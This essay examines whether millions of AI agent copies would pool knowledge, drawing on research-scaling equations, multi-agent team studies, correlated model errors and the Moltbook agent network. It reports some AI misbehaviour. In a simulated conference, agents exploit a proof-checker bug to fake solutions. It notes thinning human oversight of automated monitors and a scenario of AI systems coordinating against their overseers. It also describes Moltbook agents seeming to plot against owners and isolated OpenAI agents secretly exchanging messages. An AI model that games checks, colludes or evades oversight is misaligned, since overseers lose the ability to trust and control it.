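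So far, though, developers have used much of their extra computing power to train larger models and let them reason for longer. They would probably use it to run more copies only if those other uses stopped being worthwhile. Investment also cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year indefinitely. If it stopped growing, the other two factors would give 4.5-fold growth a year, and the population would reach about 1.8 million after five years instead of 100 million.

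### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues set out seven bottlenecks that might slow or stop progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, and something that might offset each.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good new training data | Data from simulations, practice and the models' own work |
| Resource demands | Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
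| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks never reach human level | Research into other designs |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers with better ideas or lower running costs |
| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning by interaction with the world, or large groups of models |
| Evaluation problem | Developers cannot test superhuman work quickly and reliably | AI systems that create tests and help people judge |
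| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

They do not know which of these will turn out to be serious. Karnofsky assumes the copies are human-level, so the limits of neural networks matter less to his argument than resource demands, which directly restrict the number of copies.

The abstraction barrier is the most interesting one for an argument from numbers. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think such a model, lacking calculus and the concept of universal gravitation, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They also suggest that even if no single system could get past the barrier, large groups might far exceed human level. It is hard to see why numbers alone would help with this problem. A million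 copies that cannot form a new concept may only recombine the old ones faster, although that could still produce a lot of useful technology.

They illustrate the evaluation problem with a simulated mathematics conference in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let agents rewrite a problem as a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. By the checker's count, the group was solving more and more problems. A population that shares discoveries easily will also spread ways of cheating like this one.

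### A million copies may count as a thousand

Even without any of these frictions, twice as many researchers rarely make twice as many discoveries. They duplicate each other's work, and the most promising projects already have people on them. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, expressed this with an equation that economists still use:

$$\dot{A} = \delta N^{\lambda} A^{\phi}.$$

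$A$ is the stock of knowledge, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it grows, $N$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ depends on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is lower the more researchers get in each other's way, and equals 1 if they don't. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a million copies contribute only as much as a thousand researchers would without crowding, because $1{,}000{,}000^{0.5} = 1{,}000$.

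| Number of copies | Equivalent at $\lambda = 0.25$ | At $\lambda = 0.5$ | At $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 13 | 173 | 2,280 |
| 1 million | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 300 million | 132 | 17,300 | 2.3 million |

Human researchers also crowd one another, so a comparison with humanity has to apply the discount to both sides. UNESCO counted just under nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. Three hundred million copies would be over thirty times as many, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ they would make discoveries about six times as fast as all of humanity, if each copy was as good as a human researcher and had the equipment it needed. That lead is much smaller than the difference in headcount, but a country that kept it up for a decade would be very far ahead.

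The same discount applies to the test of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues propose, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. They add that a superintelligence should need perhaps a tenth of that time. Suppose there are 30,000 experts. Without crowding, 300,000 copies of equal ability could do the same work in one year. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a tenfold increase in speed takes a hundred times as many workers, so the job would need three million copies, which is still under a hundredth of Karnofsky's population.

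Economists have not settled on a value for $\lambda$. *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio* (Kortum, 1993) reported estimates between 0.1 and 0.6 for how strongly patents respond to research spending. At 0.1, a million copies would count as about four, and at 0.6, as about four thousand. Patents are an imperfect measure of discoveries, and no country or industry has ever increased its research a millionfold, so these figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) divided progress by the number of researchers to measure research productivity, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ at 1. It found that chipmakers needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep improving chips at the same rate.

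Genewein and colleagues use this last result to argue that harder research may be only a minor obstacle. A developer could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the developer could keep them running permanently after a little over a year. The comparison is fair for labour only, as they acknowledge.

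Copies might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because identical models given the same problem tend to have the same ideas. But they might do so less if they could instantly check what every other copy was working on. Estimating $\lambda$ for copies would require experiments on teams of agents.

AI research offers some evidence about speed. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take about ten times the gain in staff productivity it had observed, which implies a gain of roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Both figures are for faster researchers, and adding the same amount of labour through extra researchers should help no more. Even on the more optimistic guess, multiplying the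 research staff by five would at most double progress.

### Thirty thousand agents

One company, Anthropic, has published a count of the agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports about 30,000 at any one time in August 2026, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports over 30,000.

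Karnofsky's population is about ten thousand times as large as the 30,000 agents. At tenfold growth a year, the gap would close in four years. The count leaves out the copies that serve Anthropic's customers, so it doesn't show how many the company could run if it stopped selling access and used all its hardware for research. Amodei's millions of instances are an estimate of that larger capacity, so we can't use the count to test it.

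The count is more useful as evidence of how much work a copy does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in the same month, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had 2,000 human researchers. If every agent were as good as one of them, the research workforce would have grown sixteenfold, and even at $\lambda = 0.5$ research would be four times as fast. Since the reported speedup is less than twofold, either $\lambda$ is below 0.25, the agents are not equivalent to researchers, or something other than labour limits the pace.

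The last two explanations both have some support. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised, and that it did none of the work without people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test in which six models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index, attempted real tasks from the institute's work. None met its standard for an employee. Agents also never get tired and cost much less than researchers, so a company can have good reasons to run thousands of them even if they are not yet as good as its staff.

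People can also slow the work down. The Decoder reports that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share $h$ of the work stays at its old pace, the whole can become at most $1/h$ times as fast. So if review takes a fifth of the time, adding agents can make the whole process at most five times as fast. A company could remove this limit by letting AI do the reviewing, but it would then know less about what its agents were doing.

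Anthropic already relies on AI for much of its supervision. An automatic monitor checks every action of the 30,000 agents before it happens. A second system flags about 100,000 records of their work each week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious cases. With ten thousand times as many agents, people would see an even smaller share unless the company increased the number of reviewers in proportion. Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous when people rely on AI in this way, because he supposes that the AI systems helping them would be coordinating with the rest.

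## Teams of agents built for a task

Several hundred million copies are of little use if they mostly get in each other's way. Researchers have begun to measure how much agents gain from working together by giving the same task to a team and to a single agent. The comparison is fair only if both use the same amount of computation. Four agents that each work for an hour use about as much as one agent that works for four hours, so the team has to do better than that one agent before we can credit its results to teamwork rather than extra computation.

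A team can gain speed, as the ten therapists do, or knowledge, as the hospital's staff do. If one agent could have done the same work given enough time, the team has gained only speed. Speed alone does not meet the condition of gain from pooling, though it could still decide who wins a race.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions. In all, they tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The teams came in four kinds:

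- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another over several rounds.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides up the task and checks what the others send back.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others exchange messages.

The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, of a single agent and of two kinds of team.

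| Task set | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Decentralised teams had a small advantage over single agents in office tasks (66%) and web research (35%). Across all task sets and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that average includes a relative gain of 81% in finance and a loss of 70% in Minecraft.

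The financial tasks divide naturally. In a centralised team, one agent could read news about regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effects on its operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent worked through its searches one at a time and did not look widely enough. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages between its agents.

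Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same total number of reasoning rounds, so a single agent got more rounds than each team member. But they estimate that the teams still used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. The extra tokens may explain part of the teams' gain in finance, but not their worse results in Minecraft, where they also used more tokens.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to improve while the overhead of coordination stayed the same. If this holds generally, better models will make teams less useful for any given job, though people will also give better models harder jobs. The threshold is only a rough guide, since decentralised teams still helped with office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time. Their statistical model picked the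 best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

Two of the study's other results are easy to misread. It reports that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold and centralised teams only 4.4-fold. These figures, drawn from the agents' records, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did. In software repair, each model attempted just 20 tasks, and the gap between single agents and the best kind of team was fewer than two tasks in 160.

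The teams had at most four agents, whereas two million gathered without a common task on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Results from such small teams do not justify conclusions about a million agents. The models also date from 2025, though Kim and colleagues report that newer models benefited from the same arrangements.

### Fifteen times the tokens

A team in everyday use seems to give a much more favourable result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Claude chatbot's web research feature, in which a lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents that search at the same time and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the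 S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

The team also cost much more to run. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* therefore puts a team's cost at 3.75 times a single agent's. Anthropic did not report how well a single agent would have done with 3.75 times its usual number of tokens. But it found that on BrowseComp, a test of searching for obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. That suggests the team did better largely because it used more tokens.

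Anthropic reasonably replies that a single agent could not have used the extra tokens well. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it may confuse similar passages even within that limit. Epoch AI cites a test in which models lose track of code that overlaps over a long history. Five agents, each with its own window, can together read far more than one. Cursor uses the same idea in its large teams, where some agents only plan and others only carry out a narrow piece of work. Cursor thinks single agents drift on long jobs because they have to keep track of the overall goal and every small detail at once.

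The philosopher Toby Ord points out that once an agent's reasoning exceeds its context window, it has to compress the earlier part into a summary. Measurements of how longer reasoning improves answers usually stop before that point, and Ord guesses that answers improve somewhat more slowly beyond it. Repeated compression over many millions of tokens could do more damage. With a large enough budget, it may therefore be better to run more agents than to run one agent for longer. Genewein and colleagues cite Ord's work in their discussion of possible "multi-agent scaling laws", which would describe how a group's abilities grow with its size. The studies they cite examine how groups trade time against total tokens, and how this depends on how the group is organised and how easily the task divides.

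It is hard to say whether the list of board members was a gain in speed or in knowledge. A single agent with good notes and unlimited time could presumably have compiled it, one company at a time. Pooling lets a team go further when the answer depends on comparing more documents than one context window can hold. But the subagents still have to summarise what they read, and the lead agent sees only the summaries, so the team will miss a decisive detail if the subagent that reads it judges it unimportant.

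Anthropic's early teams also wasted a lot of work. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When a lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated current supply chains. More detailed instructions reduced these problems. In 2025 Anthropic still considered most programming a poor fit for teams, because the parts of a programming task depend on one another and agents were not yet good at coordinating as they worked.

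### A thousand agents, ten times as fast

Anthropic says that searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%, a tenfold gain in speed. Amdahl's law, which also limits what a company gains when human review stays slow, shows how much further more agents could take this. If a share $s$ of the work is sequential and $n$ agents can divide the rest perfectly, the work goes faster by a factor of

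$$S(n)=\frac{1}{s+\dfrac{1-s}{n}}.$$

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and one of those hours is sequential because the lead agent has to plan at the start and write the answer at the end. Ten agents finish in 1.9 hours, about five times as fast. A thousand agents finish in one hour and about 30 seconds. The sequential work always takes an hour, so the gain can't exceed tenfold. Anthropic's best case must therefore have had very little sequential work. Five subagents that each use three tools at once can run 15 searches at a time, but a tenfold gain is still possible only if less than 4% of the work is sequential.

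Amdahl's law is also optimistic, because it assumes that agents cost nothing to coordinate. Suppose the lead agent in the ten-hour job needs 36 seconds to brief each agent and read its report. The total time in hours is then

$$T(n)=1+\frac{9}{n}+0.01\,n.$$

Thirty agents would finish fastest, in 1.6 hours. A hundred would take about 2.1 hours, and a thousand would take 11, longer than a single agent would.

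*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in the token use of teams that build applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. As the teams grew, tokens per agent fell at first, reached their lowest point at around eight agents, and then rose again, while the total kept rising throughout. This result covers only token use, so a team of eight may not build the best application or finish it soonest.

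AI teams may be able to reduce the time spent on coordination more than people can. Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations need many layers of management because a manager can talk to only a few people, while an AI chief executive might talk directly to every employee. In the example, this would shrink the 36 seconds but not the sequential hour. That hour can still become a smaller share of the work if the team takes on a larger job. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about Amdahl's law in 1988, when he observed that people with bigger machines usually tackle bigger problems. A thousand agents may write one report hardly faster than a hundred do, but they can read ten times as many documents for it in the same time.

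### When agents make the same mistakes

Even a team that can do all its work in parallel and communicate without overhead may learn little by pooling its members' judgements. Suppose a thousand agents each estimate the melting point of a new alloy. The average will be very accurate if some guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons, because their errors largely cancel, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory, the average will contain the same mistake.

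Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of agents has the same correlation, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With $m$ fully independent agents, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The $n$ agents are therefore worth

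$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{1}{\rho+\dfrac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.6$, a thousand agents are worth about 1.7.

The last expression has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the sequential share. So a single table gives both the gain in speed and the number of independent judgements:

| Sequential share, or correlation of errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
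|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The formula applies when agents answer the same question and the team averages their answers, and it is a rough guide when they vote. It doesn't apply to agents that divide up a stack of documents, since each contributes something different. It also understates the benefit of adding agents when correct answers are easy to recognise. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success, and a program can check proofs, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce a valid proof. Shared errors still matter, because a thousand agents that all lack the same idea may all fail.

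### How alike models are

Several studies have measured how similar the answers of language models are, but most of their figures are not values of $\rho$.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one public set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

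It would be a mistake to read this as $\rho = 0.6$. The correlation depends on how often two models fail on the same questions, whereas the 60% describes what they answer once both have failed. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on 4% of the questions and $\rho$ is zero. If both fail on 12%, then

$$\rho=\frac{0.12-0.20^2}{0.20\times 0.80}=0.5.$$

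In either case they could agree on the wrong answer 60% of the time. This matters when agents vote, because wrong votes spread over several options can lose to a minority of correct votes, but wrong votes for the same option will often win. The study also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, which makes it harder to get independent judgements by using several of the best models.

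*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a measure closer to $\rho$. It compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated and their accuracy the same as before, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If the two models in the example answer yes-or-no questions and fail together on 12% of them, they agree on 84%. They would agree on 68% if their errors were unrelated, so $\kappa = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5$, the same as $\rho$. The two measures are always equal when the questions are yes-or-no, the models are equally accurate, and we count only the answer each model chooses. With more options, $\kappa$ also depends on whether the models choose the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as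 the models became more capable.

Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests that have no single correct answer. They asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time 50 times. Most of the answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. Over a larger set of requests, the average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. A program calculated this by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. We can't convert the result to $\rho$, since a metaphor has no error to correlate, but it suggests that a thousand agents asked for new ideas may produce only a handful of different ones.

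Kim, Gu and colleagues compared texts in a similar way in their experiments on teams and got averages between 0.41 and 0.50. This doesn't measure shared error either, because two agents that both find the correct profit figure in a filing would count as similar. None of these studies measured $\rho$ for a team of agents at work, and the 0.6 in the table is an illustration rather than an estimate.

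### Varied models, different roles and changing connections

If shared errors are the problem, a few different models may be worth more than many copies of one. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.6 between copies of the same model but only 0.2 between different models. A thousand copies of one model are then worth 1.7 independent agents, while ten agents, each from a different model, are worth 3.6. Using a hundred copies of each of the ten models would raise this only to 4.2.

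Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. A diverse group explores more hypotheses, pursues unpopular ones for longer, and can let some members take risks while others check carefully. For decades, most researchers believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, partly because one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept studying bacteria and turned out to be right. In a group of identical agents that had all read that study, perhaps none would have continued.

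Their mathematical support is a 2004 proof by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain assumptions, a diverse group of problem solvers does better than a group of the individually best ones. One assumption is that for every answer short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it. That is especially doubtful for AI models that have all learned from much the same text. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that with assumptions like this the theorem has little content, though Singer has defended the importance of diversity in his own work. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely mostly on human science and simplified models of it, and they agree that multi-agent systems do not yet fully have the kind of diversity they recommend.

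Different roles might provide some of this variety even when every agent runs the same model. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a market. Each agent has written instructions that determine when it may act and what it does. At every step, the eligible agents bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent collects a reward if the task succeeds. For example, suppose a planner bids 2, an agent that carries out the plan bids 3, a checker bids 4, and the reward is 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, so it earns 1. The second agent also earns 1, and the checker earns 6. An agent can thus profit from useful early work without a manager judging its contribution. Variations of successful agents replace those that run out of money.

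Qi and colleagues tested a market of agents, all running on a small Llama model, on school competition mathematics. It solved 15.9% of problems at first. After training it averaged 43.9%, with a best run of 57.0%, while the same model as a single agent solved 51.9%. The market did better in financial research, where it reached 60%, against 45% for a single agent with the same model and access to every tool. In a task that involved moving data between computers cheaply, its average cost was 673, against 930 for a rival method that improves a single program. These results suggest that copies with different instructions can sometimes outperform one copy that does everything. However, the mathematics comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of working as a group, because the market had a series of training tasks in which to find good instructions, while the single agent was the ordinary model.

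Specialisation might also help more over time than a single test can show. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with every physics book available. Similarly, agents that specialise could save resources and spend them on further specialists. Genewein and colleagues consider most specialisation in current AI teams superficial, because the agents are the same general model given different instructions, and they don't know whether this will change.

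A team's performance also depends on which members communicate with each other. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on groups of people, AI agents, or both. When a problem is easy, dense connections help because a good answer spreads quickly. On harder problems, they can make everyone settle on the first decent answer. Studies of language-model agents have found that moderately sparse connections work best, and that agents tend to conform to one another. Diversity of values among agents improved performance up to a point, but too much made the group unstable.

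A network can also change during the work. Hemmatian and colleagues report that in experiments with people, networks that gradually added connections could outperform any fixed network, because members first explored separately and then combined what they had found. An operator could easily do the same with AI agents by blocking messages at first and allowing them later. The results of Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that someone would then have to compare the findings carefully, because in most of their tests, teams that merely joined separate answers together did worse than a single agent.

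Variety has a drawback for an AI collective that it doesn't have for a human team. Quite different models can't average their weights, which is the fastest way to share what they learn, so they have to rely on messages and notes. Identical copies can share what they learn through their weights, but they also share every mistake stored in those weights. An operator can make some of the copies' errors less alike by giving them different documents to read, but no amount of averaging will remove a mistake that all of them learned in training.

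## Moltbook: two million agents with no common task

Agents in an assigned team have to read one another's work because they are given a task and usually a role. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have no such obligation. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Much as people do on the discussion site Reddit, agents post in topic communities (called submolts), comment on posts and vote them up or down. Humans are only supposed to watch. If linking many capable agents were enough to make them pool their knowledge, the agents on Moltbook should have done so.

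### Who runs the agents

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's files and messaging apps. Fortune (2026) reports that people run it on their own hardware, tell their agents to join Moltbook, and typically give them a few simple personality traits. Owners write these instructions in text files, including one named SOUL.md. The agents also have other work, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares them to software developers who answer questions on a public forum alongside their jobs.

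Moltbook's web page is for human visitors. Agents use only the site's API, an interface through which programs exchange data, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone*. According to i-SCOOP's *A social network where humans aren't allowed to post*, an agent opens a file of instructions and registers an account, and then a timer prompts it every few hours to fetch new posts and perhaps write something. The posts go into its context window along with everything else it is working on. Some owners add memory files, but *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that these usually don't hold everything an agent has read, because it would not fit. So an agent may have no trace of a post by its next visit, though it still has its owner's instructions.

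Owners can also intervene more directly by dictating posts, which are then not evidence of what agents learn from each other. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* cites a CNBC investigation that found people seemed to be directing individual posts and comments. In the site's first days, 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take over any agent and post in its name. Schlicht's team fixed this, but humans may have written some of the early posts that alarmed people, in which agents seemed to plot against their owners.

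The number of agents is also misleading. Moltbook had about 2.8 million registered agents when Meta bought it, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only about 185,000 that had been active. In February, the security firm Wiz found that 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of nearly 90 each.

### Three tasks for a society of agents

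*Superminds Test*, published in April 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure whether these agents know more together than apart. To pass, the group has to beat its best member without anyone imposing a hierarchy or procedure on it. The researchers created "probing agents", accounts that looked like ordinary ones but posted tasks with known answers and did not guide the discussion that followed.

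The tasks came in three tiers. The hardest tier tested joint reasoning with 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

The second tier tested whether agents would combine information from several sources. The researchers posted 103 school arithmetic problems and had other probing agents supply the necessary facts in separate comments. One post asked how many points a girl named Ara had scored in her basketball career. According to the comments, she had played for four years, played 40 games a year, and scored 21 points a game. Anyone who read all three comments could multiply the numbers to get 3,360.

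The third tier needed only basic interaction. Fifty posts started a counting game in which each reply had to give the next number.

| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Replies | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 111 | 4 |
| Scattered arithmetic | 103 | 90.3% | 17 | 11 |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 17 | 6 |

Four of the exam questions (0.19%) received at least one comment with the right answer. The researchers also had a model judge each discussion as a whole, so the group would get credit if partial answers added up to a correct one. By that measure, the agents solved only three. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many OpenClaw agents use, solved 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions by themselves, with extended reasoning switched off.

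Nearly all of that very large gap comes from questions that nobody tried to answer. On the 35 questions that did get replies, the group solved three, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven. Even this difference may be noise. When the researchers gave the two models the same 35 questions in another part of the study, GPT-5.2 solved three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved six. The exam therefore shows that Moltbook's agents don't gather to solve hard problems, but it provides very little evidence of how well they would do if they tried.

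Most of the discussions that did take place were poor. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the question. The researchers removed comments that gave an answer outright and showed the rest to nine models to see whether the discussion contained useful hints. Three models did better with the comments than without them, one did the same, and five did worse. Most of these differences amount to only one to three of the 35 questions. In at least one case, a comment about how squaring coordinates distorts a shape led GPT-5.1 to correct its answer to a geometry problem.

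### Why so few replies

The researchers conclude that the agents fail because they interact too little, not because they lack ability. Each tier tests something that the tier above it requires, so failure on the easier tasks can explain failure on the hard ones. Agents that don't reliably answer a post with the number 2 won't work through a proof together. In the arithmetic task, 12 of the 17 replies attempted a solution and 11 of those were right, so the agents that took part could combine facts from several comments.

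This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, which any current model can do, although the 12 attempts came from agents that chose to answer and may not be typical. It fits the counting game less well, because only six of 17 replies continued the sequence and ten were spam or off topic. The agents that wrote those ten could surely count but needed a reason to pay attention, so more replies of the same kind would not have helped.

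The 98.4% figure overstates how often Moltbook's agents ignore each other, because the exam questions got unusually few replies. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected about a million posts from the site's first month and found that 65.6% received no comment. The counting posts went without comment about as often, but an exam question was some twenty times less likely to get a reply than an ordinary post. Perhaps the agents had nothing to say about hummingbird anatomy, or the site seldom showed them posts from new accounts.

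The agents comment a lot but rarely continue a conversation. The posts that Feng and colleagues collected had three comments each on average, and since two thirds had none, the others had about nine. Replies to replies were rare, at 0.5%, and both agents had commented on each other's posts in only 2.9% of pairs. *Superminds Test* found the same pattern across the site. The most popular posts attracted nearly ten different commenters, but the discussion seldom went beyond one round. In a single round, an agent can add a fact to a thread, but it can't find out that someone has spotted its mistake or build on the correction.

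### Whether the agents influence one another

An agent might still learn from posts it never answers. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs of this in what agents wrote afterwards. All three also worked on *Superminds Test*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

One of their tests checked whether votes influenced what agents wrote about. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checked which group its next ten posts resembled more. An agent that learned from votes would write more about security if its security posts were popular and its poems were not. They then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random to see what chance alone would produce. The results were almost the same, so votes had no visible effect on the agents' choice of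 topics.

Li and colleagues also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Its writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. They call this "interaction without influence". When they asked agents to name the site's most influential members, the agents disagreed, and some referred to things that did not exist.

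Both tests measure only what agents write about. This is a reasonable way to detect changes in their interests, but it could easily miss useful knowledge they gain. In one submolt, an agent posted a detailed guide to controlling an Android phone remotely. Another agent might have saved the method and used it for its owner the next day, but if it kept posting about philosophy, nobody could detect this from Moltbook's posts alone.

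Feng and colleagues found more influence. They report that agents posted more after their most popular post, especially agents with many votes overall, and that their later posts had less to do with their declared interests. This doesn't contradict the other study, since an agent can post more often without writing more of what was popular. But the evidence that agents posted more is weak, because Feng and colleagues measured what share of an agent's posts came after its most popular one. If early posts got more votes because Moltbook was then in the news, most of an agent's posts would come after its most popular one even if it ignored votes.

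They also found recognisable styles of post in 130 of the 189 submolts they examined. One format, for trading tokens, accounted for 57% of all posts in their data and 96% of those on 9 February. This looks like a technique spreading rapidly through a population, but it could equally be the result of owners telling large numbers of agents to collect tokens, and the posts alone aren't enough to tell which. Of 886 posts elsewhere on the site that discussed the token messages, about a third were complaints.

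Most of this fits what we know of how the agents work. An agent's weights are fixed, so another agent's post can affect it only while the post, or a note about it, is in its context window. The owner's instructions are in the context window every time the agent runs. Consistent with this, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on its SOUL.md file and little on feedback from others. Some owners let their agents edit this file, so something an agent reads could change the agent permanently. Some of these agents have drifted from their original personality, and a few have become hostile.

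### What a forum can and cannot test

Language models influence each other much more under other conditions. *Got a Secret?* (2026) contrasts the inertia on Moltbook with controlled experiments in which populations of models settle on shared conventions that a committed minority can later overturn. In one such experiment, reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues had pairs of agents repeatedly choose a name from a list. The agents earned points if they chose the same name, and could see how their own recent rounds had gone. The whole population came to use one name without any central direction. Unlike these agents, Moltbook's had no common goal, often kept no record of what they had read, and could ignore any post.

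There is also no human comparison, because nobody has posted the same 2,158 exam questions on a human social network. Most would probably get no serious answer there either, but that wouldn't show that people can't pool knowledge. They pool it in laboratories and on Wikipedia, where they share a purpose and keep a common record. A fair test of an AI collective would give the agents both and compare the group with its best member at the same cost.

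Moltbook is therefore good evidence against the idea that large numbers of linked agents will start to pool knowledge by themselves, but weak evidence about collectives that somebody has organised or whose members have their own reasons to cooperate. In July 2026, by contrast, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI testing organisation METR.

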